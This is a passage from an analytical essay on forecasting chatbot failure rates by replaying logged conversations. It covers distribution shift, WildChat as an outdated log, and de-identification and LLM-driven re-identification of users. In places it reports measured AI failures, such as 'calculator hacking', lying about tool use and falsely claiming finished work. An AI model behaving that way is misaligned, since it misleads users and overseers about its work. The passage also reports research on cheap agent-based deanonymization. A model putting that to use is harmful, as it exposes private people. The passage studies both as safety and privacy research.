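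Before attributing the gap between 10.6 and 32.1 to users, a developer should check GPT-5.4's rate when replayed on its own conversations. A rate near 32.1 would suggest that the conversations changed, while a rate near 10.6 would suggest that the replay setting caused the gap. Williams and colleagues don't include this rate in their published tables, but their limit of about 2.5x implies that the change in conversations could have raised the rate from 10.6 to about 26.5 at most. On these figures, the replay setting must account for the remaining factor of at least 1.2, and possibly for the whole gap.

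Any part that does come from the conversations could still have several causes, and a developer with the logs could look for signs of each:

| Possible cause | What the developer would expect to find |
|---|---|
| People start different kinds of conversation | GPT-5.4's replayed rate is also higher on opening messages alone |
| GPT-5.4 continues the tone of its own earlier replies | The rate rises in long conversations, although users' messages are much the same as before |
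| People react differently to GPT-5.4 | After similar openings, users' later messages express more attachment than they did with GPT-5.2 |

The middle row doesn't depend on users behaving differently. In the forecast, GPT-5.4 continued conversations in which GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies. If those replies were more reserved, GPT-5.4 may have matched them. In real use, GPT-5.4 would have been continuing from its own earlier replies, and a slightly too intimate sentence in one reply could have made the next more intimate still.

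OpenAI's stress tests with simulated users don't seem to have predicted the increase either. According to its system card, GPT-5.4 outperformed earlier models on all the dynamic mental health evaluations. If these include the one for emotional reliance, GPT-5.4 improved on that test, but the real rate then rose about 2.5-fold. Both results can be true because the test used difficult simulated users, while the real rate covers all users. A model can get better at resisting someone who demands that it replace their friends and still tell people who never asked for this "you don't need anyone else" more often than before.

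## Do past users stand for future users?

A replay forecast assumes that the new model will receive roughly the same mix of conversations as the old one. If the mix changes, the forecast can be wrong even when the new model answers every prefix exactly as it would in the real product. Williams and colleagues call this change a prefix-distribution shift. In their GPT-5.4 study, it caused less error than flaws in the replay setting, but the study covered only one release and a gap of a few months.

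### Why the mix changes

Future conversations may differ from past ones because new people join, the season or the news changes, or the product gains a feature. Users may also react to the new model itself. A developer needs to know which of these is happening, because the remedies differ.

New users seem to have caused most of the change in how people used Microsoft's Bing Copilot. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users from April to September 2024 and sampled about 1,000 conversations a day. Both samples left out anyone who had used the chatbot between January and March, so most users in them were probably new. Over the six months, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, and requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The changes in the daily samples were about three times as large as those within individual users' histories, because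 people who joined later used the chatbot differently from earlier users.

ChatGPT's users behaved differently. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, estimate that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. They attribute this mainly to changing usage within groups of people who signed up at the same time, rather than to new users. Both results may be right, since the products and periods differ. A group's usage can also change without any member changing what they use ChatGPT for, for instance if people who used it for work switch to a company account, which the study doesn't cover.

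If newcomers cause the drift, a developer can give more weight to conversations from recently opened accounts, as long as it keeps the sign-up month when removing other account details. But if everyone's habits are changing, no part of the log resembles future conversations. Both may be happening with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use it for a broader range of tasks over time and that its user base is becoming more diverse. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year in France and Czechia.

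What people use AI for depends partly on the time of year. About 10% of ChatGPT messages ask for tutoring or teaching, so a school holiday alone can change the mix of conversations. The GPT-5.4 forecast used conversations from December 11 to January 31, a period that includes Christmas, while the real rates came from two weeks in March.

A new feature can change the mix of requests within days. When ChatGPT gained better image generation in spring 2025, Chatterji and colleagues recorded a large spike in multimedia requests in April. The share later fell but stayed well above its earlier level, so conversations from March would have understated the later demand for images, and those from the middle of the spike would have overstated it.

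### When the model changes the conversations

Some predictions influence the outcome they are meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced a mathematical framework for this in machine learning. For example, if a lender's model labels an applicant as risky, the lender may charge higher interest, which makes the applicant more likely to default. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) uses this case to explain that old records are a poor guide to a new model because they show how borrowers fared at the interest rates the old model led to.

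A chatbot's replies influence the data that its developer collects next. If a model ends most replies with an offer to do more, many of the users' next messages will accept that offer. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 300 people and found that the share of conversations in which someone followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%, with a marked increase after the release of GPT-4o. If a revised norm rules out such offers, the old log will contain many acceptances that the new model would never have prompted.

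Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a review with the same main title as the 2020 paper, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once a model θ is in use. If φ is the old model and θ the new one, the new model's expected loss in real use is

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

If each failure counts as 1 and every other reply as 0, the risk is the failure rate. An ideal replay measures Risk(θ, D(φ)), which is how often the new model fails in the old model's conversations. The term in brackets is the change in that rate that comes from people reacting to the new model, and it can't be calculated from the old log. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the equation is true by definition, but it shows which quantity a replay leaves out.

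"Performative Prediction" defines a sensitivity, ε, such that the distance between the data distributions two models produce is at most ε times the distance between the models' parameters. If ε is small, a small change to the model would change users' behaviour only a little, which would be a reason to trust replay more for one revised norm than for a whole new model. But the distance between parameters is a poor measure of what users notice. Adding a sentence to the system prompt changes none of the model's parameters, yet it can make the model refuse an entire subject.

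A log can also favour the norm that produced it. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot answers every mention of sadness with only a helpline number, and users eventually stop mentioning sadness. The developer then replays the log with a gentler norm and finds almost no benefit, because hardly any of the remaining conversations are about sadness. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own use produces. Another model might still do better once people had responded to that model instead.

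Past users may also differ from the new users a revised norm would attract. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask what an app's existing users can reveal about its potential users when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, the existing users' behaviour fits the predictions and everyone else's contradicts them. Similarly, the chatbot users who stayed with the old model may be those who liked its manner, in which case their conversations are weak evidence about new users.

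During a gradual release, a developer could measure users' reactions separately from the other causes by randomly assigning users to the old or new model for the same weeks, then replaying the new model on conversations from both groups.

| New model's failures | Per 100,000 | What differs from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed on last month's conversations with the old model | 10 | |
| Replayed on this week's conversations with the old model | 12 | Season, events and new users |
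| Replayed on this week's conversations with the new model | 18 | How people and conversations respond to the new model |
| In real use this week | 27 | The product instead of the replay setting |

Here the passage of time raises the rate by a factor of 1.2, and reactions to the model and flaws in the replay setting each raise it by a factor of 1.5, so the real rate is 2.7 times the forecast. The increase from 12 to 18 includes changes within a conversation, such as a user's response to the new model's earlier replies. A feature that only the new model has would also affect this increase. The test comes too late to protect the new model's first users, but it would show how much to trust the next replay.

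### How much of OpenAI's error came from the conversations?

Williams and colleagues had no randomised groups, so they could only separate changes in the conversations from flaws in the replay setting. They did this with three comparisons:

| Rates compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations, and GPT-5.4 in real use | Environment fidelity: how closely the replay's software, tools and settings match the product |
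| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, and on its own | Prefix-distribution shift |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, and GPT-5.4 in real use | The full forecast error |

The errors can cancel: if an unrealistic setting halves the measured rate and outdated conversations double it, the forecast will be right by accident. The forecast for help with violent crime matched the real rate, but the match alone doesn't show that both errors were small.

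For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the replay setting. With a perfect setting, the largest error would have been about 2.5x, compared with the 21x error for calculator hacking. If the change in conversations explains at most a factor of 2.5, replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations would have raised the calculator hacking forecast from 1.7 to no more than about 4.3 per 100,000, an eighth of the real rate.

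The remaining 2.5x combines all the causes of drift, and some of it may be chance. The extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 would correspond to about two flagged replies in a sample of 200,000. If a second replay flagged five, the smoothed rates would differ by a factor of 2.2, and a difference of that size can easily arise by chance with so few flagged replies.

An error of 2.5x would still matter to a developer with a strict limit, since the real rate could be 30 per 100,000 when the forecast was 12. OpenAI expects the unrealistic replay setting, which is an engineering problem, to be easier to fix than the shift in conversations. If so, that shift will account for a growing share of the error as replays become more realistic.

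### Are the newest logs the best?

Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from long periods, hoping to cover more kinds of use and depend less on the season. They later concluded that recent conversations might have been better. When the measurement of real rates began, the newest conversation used for the GPT-5.4 forecast was already almost six weeks old, and the oldest was three months old.

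The evidence comes from weekly failure rates in the earlier deployments. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though the largest changes were between models. If a rate can change this much while the model stays the same, last week's conversations should be a better guide to next week than conversations from two months ago.

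However, OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during these deployments, so a weekly change in failures may not reflect a change in what users wrote. If a new system prompt caused a drop in harassment, sampling newer conversations would do little to improve the forecast, because the candidate runs with its own system prompt.

Chance may also explain part of the variation. The GPT-5.2 sample had about 200,000 conversations from a little over seven weeks. If the weekly rates come from that sample, each week has about 27,000 conversations. A failure that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies would then appear once or twice in an average week, and a week with none could follow a week with three even if nothing had changed.

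A cleaner test would replay one model, with one fixed system prompt, on conversations from each week. Any difference between weeks beyond chance would have to come from the conversations. The developer could run this test before release, since it doesn't need the candidate's real rates.

Until someone publishes such a test, the case for recent logs is plausible but unproven, and it concerns short-range forecasts. OpenAI measured GPT-5.4's real rates over only two weeks, while a revised norm may stay in force for a year, through exams, elections and holidays. To check how much the choice of period matters, a developer could make one forecast from the last fortnight and another from the whole year. If the forecasts differ, the developer should report the range instead of picking one.

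The most recent two weeks would usually contain enough conversations. Chatterji and colleagues report that ChatGPT's consumer plans received about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even a sample of a million is a tiny part of one day's traffic.

### Reweighting the old conversations

If a developer expects some kinds of conversation to become more common, it can adjust the forecast without a new log. It sorts the prefixes into groups, measures the failure rate in each, and combines the rates using the shares it expects in future:

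r = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + …,

where q is a group's future share of replies and r is its failure rate in the replay.

Suppose the candidate fails in 400 of every 100,000 replies in crisis conversations and in 20 of every 100,000 elsewhere. If crisis conversations supply 1% of replies, the overall rate per 100,000 is

0.01 × 400 + 0.99 × 20 = 23.8.

If their share rises to 3%, it becomes

0.03 × 400 + 0.97 × 20 = 31.4.

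The rate rises by almost a third, although the candidate hasn't become worse at either kind of conversation. A developer that compared only the totals before and after release might wrongly blame the revised norm.

The future share of crisis conversations is a guess, so it is often more useful to calculate how large that share can get before the forecast exceeds a limit. If the developer will accept at most 30 failures per 100,000, the forecast stays within the limit until crisis conversations reach about 2.6% of replies. The developer can then monitor that share after release.

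The share of crisis conversations can also decide which norm looks better. An alternative draft might halve the failures in crisis conversations to 200 per 100,000 but raise those elsewhere from 20 to 22, perhaps through needless warnings. If crisis conversations are 1% of the total, both drafts have about 23.8 failures per 100,000. If they are 3%, the alternative has 27.3 and the other draft has 31.4.

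A new norm can even lower the overall rate by driving people away. If a cold new norm leads half of the people in crisis to stop writing, their share falls to 0.5% and the overall rate drops from 23.8 to 21.9, even though no reply has improved. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "steering" for cases where a model achieves a lower loss by changing the data instead of performing better on the original data. A developer should therefore publish each group's rate and size along with the overall rate.

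Reweighting can make the forecast less precise. Among 100,000 random prefixes, only 1,000 would come from crisis conversations, and the candidate would fail on about four of them. The 95% interval for the failure rate in crisis conversations would then run from about 110 to 1,020 per 100,000. If these conversations had a 3% share, the overall forecast could be anywhere from about 23 to 50 per 100,000, even if the rate elsewhere were known exactly. The developer can narrow this range by sampling more crisis conversations and then weighting them back to their expected share. With 30,000 of them, it would expect 120 failures and an interval of roughly 330 to 480 per 100,000 for crisis conversations.

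The method also assumes that conversations within a group stay the same. If crisis conversations become longer and more intense, and the candidate's failure rate in them rises from 400 to 600, the overall rate at a 3% share will be 37.4 rather than 31.4. Narrower groups reduce this problem, but each contains fewer prefixes and its future share is harder to guess.

### Uses that aren't in the log

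Reweighting can't correct for a use that never appears in the log. The proper weight for a group is its future share divided by its past share, and a group whose past share is zero has no conversations to weight.

Suppose the developer releases the revised norm with a tool that lets the chatbot send email. The woman with the printer pages could now ask it to email all her colleagues and accuse them. No old prefix contains such a request, because the old model couldn't send anything. A replay can show whether the candidate agrees with her, but not whether it would send the accusation.

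The developer can still calculate how much the gap might matter. If the email tool will supply 2% of replies and the candidate fails in u of every 100,000 of them, the earlier overall rate of 23.8 becomes

0.98 × 23.8 + 0.02 × u.

The total hardly changes if u is 20, but rises to 43.3 if u is 1,000. Nothing in the log favours either value, so the developer has to write or simulate email conversations, or release the tool to a small group first. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden, large change in a model's capabilities.

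Replaying old conversations can still reveal a new failure if people were already using chatbots for the kind of task in which it occurs. When Sheahan and Carroll replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often as it did in real use. The original conversations contained no examples of the behaviour, but people were already asking chatbots to do sums.

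### WildChat as a test of old conversations

Those public conversations came from WildChat, whose creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the website Hugging Face to people who agreed to share their chats. OpenAI's researchers replayed them with models released up to three years later, so WildChat is a hard test of using outdated logs.

Williams and colleagues gave 100,000 WildChat conversations to each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Recent production conversations gave clearly better forecasts, with an average error of 1.75x against 2.44x, but the old ones were still useful, and for most categories the average error stayed within a factor of three. (These are means, so they shouldn't be set beside the median of 1.5x for OpenAI's main forecasts.)

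WildChat was less useful for choosing between models. The replays picked the better of two models only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At that accuracy, a developer relying on WildChat to choose between two versions of a norm would pick the worse one more than a third of the time. Accuracy might be lower for norms, since two versions of one model usually differ less than two separate releases.

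The extra error reflects more than the age of the conversations. WildChat's conversations also came from different users on a different website. The researchers always replayed the last reply in a WildChat conversation, whereas their production sample could stop at any user message. Most of the conversations were short. About 67% of those in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

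WildChat's users may also be unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson found that its conversations resembled those of Copilot's most active users and that many looked like automated requests. Karnam and colleagues compared 300 of WildChat's most active users with the 300 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories. The donors averaged 6.0 exchanges per conversation, and the WildChat users averaged 2.6. WildChat's users also knew that others would read their chats, which may have made them more guarded. WildChat is therefore a weak basis for testing a norm on emotional reliance, which often concerns long, private conversations.

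A larger edition of WildChat runs to July 2025, but Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in its later months from prompts that repeated the same template for tasks such as translation. They excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis.

The results for WildChat also depend on which models the researchers included. Sheahan and Carroll's companion post adds two models to the three in the paper and uses a slightly different list of failures, so its figures differ:

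| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus GPT-5 and o3 |
| Average error for misalignment, grader sees the reasoning | 2.5x | 3.6x |
| Average error for misalignment, grader doesn't see it | 3.1x | 4.0x |

In both analyses, hiding the reasoning made the forecasts somewhat worse. The effect was strongest for concealed uncertainty, where Sheahan and Carroll's error roughly tripled. Without the reasoning, a grader can hardly tell whether a model is confident or concealing uncertainty.

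WildChat fails most clearly on behaviour in agentic work, where a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, and report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6x in the table, which covers all six categories and two others. A few extreme misses probably account for most of the larger figure. Still, a separate score based on likelihood was also significantly worse for these categories, so WildChat is a poor choice for testing a norm about how a model should use tools.

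### What can outside evaluators do?

A regulator or university usually can't obtain a company's private conversations, but anyone can download WildChat and give the same prefixes to models from competing companies. Sheahan and Carroll tried this with 10,000 prompts and 15 models from four companies. Companies differ on what content is acceptable, so the researchers gave the judge, GPT-5.4, no list of violations and asked it to flag any behaviour it judged misaligned.

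They compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both rankings. The rankings had a correlation of 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order.

This agreement is less informative than it looks. Newer models tended to score better on both tests, so ranking the models by release date might also have matched each test's ranking fairly well. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may mostly measure general quality, such as following instructions and not inventing facts, rather than the rare, serious failures that Petri is meant to find. They also had to infer some model names in the Petri results from release dates.

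The judge may have favoured other OpenAI models, whose policies resemble its own. Replacing it with o3 reversed the order of only 5 of 105 model pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the concern remains. A judge from another company would have been a better test. Nobody compared the ranking with failure rates in real use, because OpenAI doesn't have its competitors' production data. The 15-model comparison therefore shows that outsiders can rank models on public conversations, but not that the ranking predicts what users will experience.

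Outsiders would probably also forecast less accurately than OpenAI did with WildChat. For their main comparison, Sheahan and Carroll ran OpenAI's models with all of the company's safety measures. An evaluator who uses a model through its developer API may not get the consumer product's system prompt, filters or tools. Testing a revised norm before release also requires access to the candidate model, which only the developer can grant.

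Williams and colleagues urge other companies to check how well public conversations predict their own models' failures. WildChat may not work as well for these companies, because it consists of conversations with OpenAI's models. A company could run this check without releasing private conversations by publishing only the forecasts and its real failure rates.

Donated histories could provide newer and longer conversations. Karnam and colleagues recruited people in the United States and four European countries, who requested their ChatGPT data under European privacy law and received $5 to donate their conversations. This produced about 138,000 conversations, some as recent as January 2026. But they came from only 300 people, so a few heavy users could distort the measured rate of a rare failure. The researchers also accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

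Replaying these histories would also require broader consent. Karnam and colleagues promised not to share the data with third parties, and they labelled it with an OpenAI model partly because the participants had already disclosed their conversations to OpenAI. An evaluator who replayed them with a competitor's model would be sending them to a company with which the participants had not chosen to share them.

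## What does de-identification protect, and what does it cost the test?

De-identification makes it harder, but not impossible, to work out who took part in a logged conversation. In recent experiments, language models with web search identified people from interviews with their names removed, in some cases for less than a dollar per attempt. De-identification can also make the test less accurate, because the identifying details it removes may be ones that a norm depends on.

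### De-identified, pseudonymised and anonymous

Suppose the woman with the printer pages had mentioned her name, her employer and her town. If the developer replaces her name and account number with a code and keeps a separate list linking the code to her, the conversation is pseudonymised. If the developer removes the account link and the identifying details, the conversation is de-identified, the term OpenAI uses for its own logs. The conversation is anonymous only if nobody could realistically identify her.

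The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to these kinds of data differently:

| Data | Position under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Pseudonymised | Personal data for anyone who can make the link. The developer needs a lawful ground for using the conversation, and the woman keeps rights such as access and deletion. |
| De-identified | Not a legal category. The conversation is personal data if someone could still identify her by means they are reasonably likely to use, and anonymous if not. |
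| Anonymous | Outside the regulation. |

What counts as "reasonably likely" depends on the cost, the time and the available technology, so a conversation that is anonymous today may be identifiable next year. It also depends on who holds the data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data can be personal for an organisation that can link it to a person, but not for a recipient with no realistic way of doing so.

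A developer that keeps its original logs can find the woman by searching them for any distinctive sentence from the cleaned copy. The replay data are therefore probably still personal data for that developer, however well its software removed the names. Her conversation also reveals something about her health, and the GDPR allows the use of health data on narrower grounds than other personal data, such as explicit consent.

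California's rule is easier to meet than the EU's, so a developer could comply with it and still hold personal data under EU law. The California Consumer Privacy Act exempts de-identified data from its rules on personal information if nobody could reasonably link the data to a particular consumer. The business must also take reasonable steps to prevent such links, promise publicly not to re-identify anyone, and bind recipients by contract.

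### OpenAI's measures

For their replays of ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues describe the following measures:

- They used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.
- They left out Temporary Chats, a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history, along with traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the developer API, the Codex coding agent and OpenAI's own employees.
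- Software removed account-linked identifiers and identifying information before any evaluation.
- They published only overall rates and statistical comparisons.

The study's replays of coding work used other data, about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees.

OpenAI calls the method "privacy-preserving", but neither its announcement nor the paper explains how the software recognises identifying information or how often it fails to. Publishing only totals protects users from the paper's readers, but protecting them from the people and systems that handle the conversations inside the company still depends on the software. When Sheahan published individual cases from ChatGPT logs, she paraphrased them and redacted direct quotes, a sensible precaution because a search engine can find an exact sentence.

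Human reviewers are a privacy risk too. Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, reports a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI let outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. No court has tested the allegation. A replay carries a similar risk because people need to check a sample of the grader's labels, and users who accepted automated analysis may not have expected a stranger to read about their delusions.

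### Why a conversation without names can identify someone

Most details in a conversation apply to many people, but few people share all of them. A town with 20,000 adults might have 40 payroll clerks. If four of them have worked nights and only one of those four has twins, a conversation that mentions all three facts points to a single person. Software that looks for names, addresses and phone numbers would remove only the town.

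Computer scientists have known for decades that structured data can identify people even after their names are removed. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of Americans. Free text was protected mainly by the effort it took a person to read it, notice the clues and search for a match, but a language model can do all of that.

A long conversation reveals more than a short one. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) found that participants in one set of interviews sometimes gave identifying details only in answer to follow-up questions, and that these details were harmless until someone combined them. A replay has the same problem because it keeps the whole prefix. The chatbot's old replies can also help identify the user. Li cites earlier research that matched ChatGPT logs to published articles containing machine-written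 text, so a user who publishes a chatbot's reply may be making part of the log public.

### Experiments with language models

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews that its AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. Li had one model search the 125 interviews with scientists for those that discussed published work, and it found 24. A second model searched the web for publications that matched each description, and Li checked the most confident matches by hand. Six of the 24 interviews matched specific publications. A paper with several authors only narrows the search to a small group, but some of the matches were dissertations, which have one author. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

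When Li reported this, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that it regarded the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li quotes an interview script telling participants that their answers wouldn't be personally attributed to them. Someone could easily agree to publication after reading that and still not expect to be identified.

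A separate team, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), got similar results in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. Their agent named 11 people from 33 of the scientists' interviews, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. They also tested it on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, after removing the links and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. These users were probably easier to identify than most because they weren't trying to hide who they were.

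The Anthropic results also look less alarming against the full set of interviews. Six matches are 25% of 24 interviews, but only about 5% of 125. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. These figures are uncertain because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the correct identities. A convincing match may be wrong, and the researchers can't count the people their agents failed to find.

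Wen and Li therefore built a test with known answers. They chose 822 people who had identified themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their lives. A language model wrote an interview for each person using facts from those pages. Wen and Li then removed names and other direct identifiers and asked 15 configurations of language models to identify each person. The five best succeeded 47% to 48% of the time. Everyone in the test had a public web page with matching facts, so the success rate for ordinary chatbot users would probably be lower.

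Two other results bear on how well cleaning can protect a log:

- The models had a fair idea of when they were right. For the six strongest configurations with search, between 18% and 45% of all the names they proposed were correct, but 89% to 97% of those they proposed with high confidence were. An attacker can discard the guesses and keep the reliable matches.
- Three models identified 15% to 28% of the people without any web search, from what they had learned in training. Cutting off the internet therefore doesn't remove the risk.

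A wrong match can also do harm. If an attacker links the conversation about the printer pages to the wrong payroll clerk, that clerk gets a reputation for paranoia. When the right person was in the search results but the model did not choose them, it named a specific wrong person in about 82% of cases.

We learn little from these experiments about whether people who know a user would recognise them. A search agent could easily fail to identify the woman with the printer pages, because there may be no web page that mentions her job or her twins, but a colleague who read the conversation might recognise her at once. The researchers also didn't attack conversations that OpenAI's software had cleaned, so we don't know how many of those users a model could identify. The experiments do show that an attempt is cheap. At Li's price, trying to identify the users in 200,000 conversations would cost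 less than $100,000, which makes it harder to argue under the GDPR that nobody is reasonably likely to do it.

### Stronger cleaning

Wen and Li tried several ways of protecting 143 of their interviews that at least one of 12 configurations had already identified. The table shows the configurations' average success rate at identifying interviews.

| Treatment | Characters changed | Average success |
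|---|---|---|
| No further treatment | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and similar items | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask them and paraphrase the rest | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that earlier attacks had exploited | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Masking, the usual practice for published datasets, including WildChat, gave the least protection. At least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of the masked interviews. False details worked better, but some models treated them as transcription errors because they contradicted the rest of the interview, and still named the right person.

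A more thorough rewrite can stop most attacks, but it loses some content. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an agent had already linked to a person or small group. AURA finds the risky passages, blanks them out and has a language model write safer replacements. After ordinary masking, three attacking models could still identify between 26 and 40 of the 53 people. After the most protective versions of AURA, they identified between zero and seven.

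The researchers checked how much information about the participants' backgrounds, in combination with what they had said, survived the rewriting, and found that about 72% to 76% did. That might be enough for a study of attitudes to AI, but the loss could affect a replay more, because the missing quarter consists largely of personal circumstances, which many norms depend on.

### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs

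The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in a federal court in New York, and they wanted ChatGPT logs as evidence. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the publishers first asked for 120 million logs, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

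OpenAI argued that the rest were irrelevant and that producing them would invade users' privacy. According to a French account, *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance obligeant OpenAI*, OpenAI compared handing over whole conversations instead of single exchanges to letting someone overhear an entire private discussion instead of five seconds of it. The comparison is fair and applies equally to replay.

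Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the proposal in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026. Stein accepted that users have a sincere interest in privacy but found three safeguards adequate: the sample's small size, the de-identification, and a protective order limiting the parties' use of the logs. He also distinguished the case from one about wiretapped phone calls, because ChatGPT's users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily.

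Stein relied on a protective order as well as de-identification, and he didn't need to decide whether the logs were anonymous. His reasoning wouldn't have applied if OpenAI had proposed to publish the same logs, because there would have been no protective order. The ruling also shows a risk for any developer that keeps logs for testing, since a court can order it to hand them to an opponent for a purpose that no user had in mind.

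The publishers and OpenAI are still fighting over the logs. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversations and hiding for two years that it had tools to search for the publishers' content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also claimed it had made the data it handed over unfit for analysis, as Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*. On August 14 OpenAI opposed the request, which, if granted, could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. It denied breaking a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search, according to Moreno (2026) in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

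The court does not appear to have decided on the sanctions. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in early November the publishers were also still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could settle the main copyright questions without a trial.

### When cleaning removes the facts that matter

Suppose a developer revises a norm so that the model no longer gives strict diet plans to anyone who says they are under 18. In 400 of 100,000 sampled prefixes, the user gives an age under 18 and asks for such a plan. The old model writes the plan 60% of the time, whatever the user's age. The candidate writes it only 10% of the time when the prefix shows that the user is a minor, but 60% of the time when it doesn't. In real use, the revision would cut failures from 240 to 40.

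Now suppose the de-identification software removes the age from 300 of the 400 prefixes. "I'm 15 and I want to lose ten kilos by June" becomes "I'm [AGE] and I want to lose ten kilos by June". The result depends on whether the grader sees the age:

| | Old model's failures | Candidate's failures | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 240 | 40 | 83% |
| Replay, age hidden from model and grader | 60 | 10 | 83% |
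| Replay, age hidden only from the model | 240 | 190 | 21% |

If the grader also reads the cleaned text, it can recognise a failure only in the 100 prefixes that still contain an age, so the forecast of 10 is a quarter of the real rate. The comparison between the models is still correct, but it uses only a quarter of the evidence. If the grader has the original age, it also counts plans as failures when the candidate couldn't have known the person was a minor. The forecast of 190 is almost five times the real rate, which makes a good revision look nearly useless.

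Even the 83% in the middle row is right only if the software removes ages at random. It might remove "I'm 15" but leave "I'm in year 10", and the candidate may be worse at recognising the indirect version.

Other norms depend on details such as the user's country, without which the model may be unable to suggest the right crisis line. If the software replaces both "my manager" and "my daughter" with "[PERSON]", the model can't determine who might be in danger from a threat. Removing details can also make it harder for a grader to check facts, as OpenAI suspected in its replay for GPT-5.5.

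A developer can avoid part of this loss by deciding which facts the norm depends on before it cleans the log. It could change an age from 15 to 14, replace a small town with another in the same country, and keep "manager" and "daughter" but remove those people's names. These changes preserve the relevant facts, but each fact kept makes the person slightly easier to identify.

If the developer has a legal basis for using the original conversations, it can also measure how much error cleaning adds to the test. It could run the same candidate on a few thousand prefixes before and after cleaning, then compare the labels pair by pair. Williams and colleagues' check of replay realism can't isolate this error because it combines any effect of cleaning with the effects of differences in software and tools.

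### The conversations that are missing

People who want to write about suicide, an affair or a crime have an obvious reason to use Temporary Chat or to refuse to let OpenAI use their data. If many people do this, the replay leaves out some of the conversations in which a failure would matter most.

Suppose excluded conversations supply 20% of all replies, and the model fails in 15 of every 100,000 of them but in only 5 of every 100,000 elsewhere. The real rate is

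0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7,

so a forecast of 5 would be too low by a factor of 1.4. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would leave out the same people.

Checking the forecast after release wouldn't reveal the error either. Williams and colleagues measured the real rates in conversations that passed the same filters, and they note that their estimates best represent this part of ChatGPT's traffic. Their accuracy results therefore apply to people who allow their data to be used and don't use a private mode.

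We don't know the size of the gap, or even its direction. People may also opt out because they write confidential code at work, which would make the excluded conversations duller than the rest. A developer could at least publish what share of its traffic the exclusions remove. It could also invite people to donate sensitive conversations for safety tests, although those who agree may differ from those who wouldn't.

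The missing conversations don't justify ignoring people's choices. If users learned that a private mode was not private, they would probably stop writing about private matters at all, and the developer would lose their trust and still lack the data.

### Synthetic conversations

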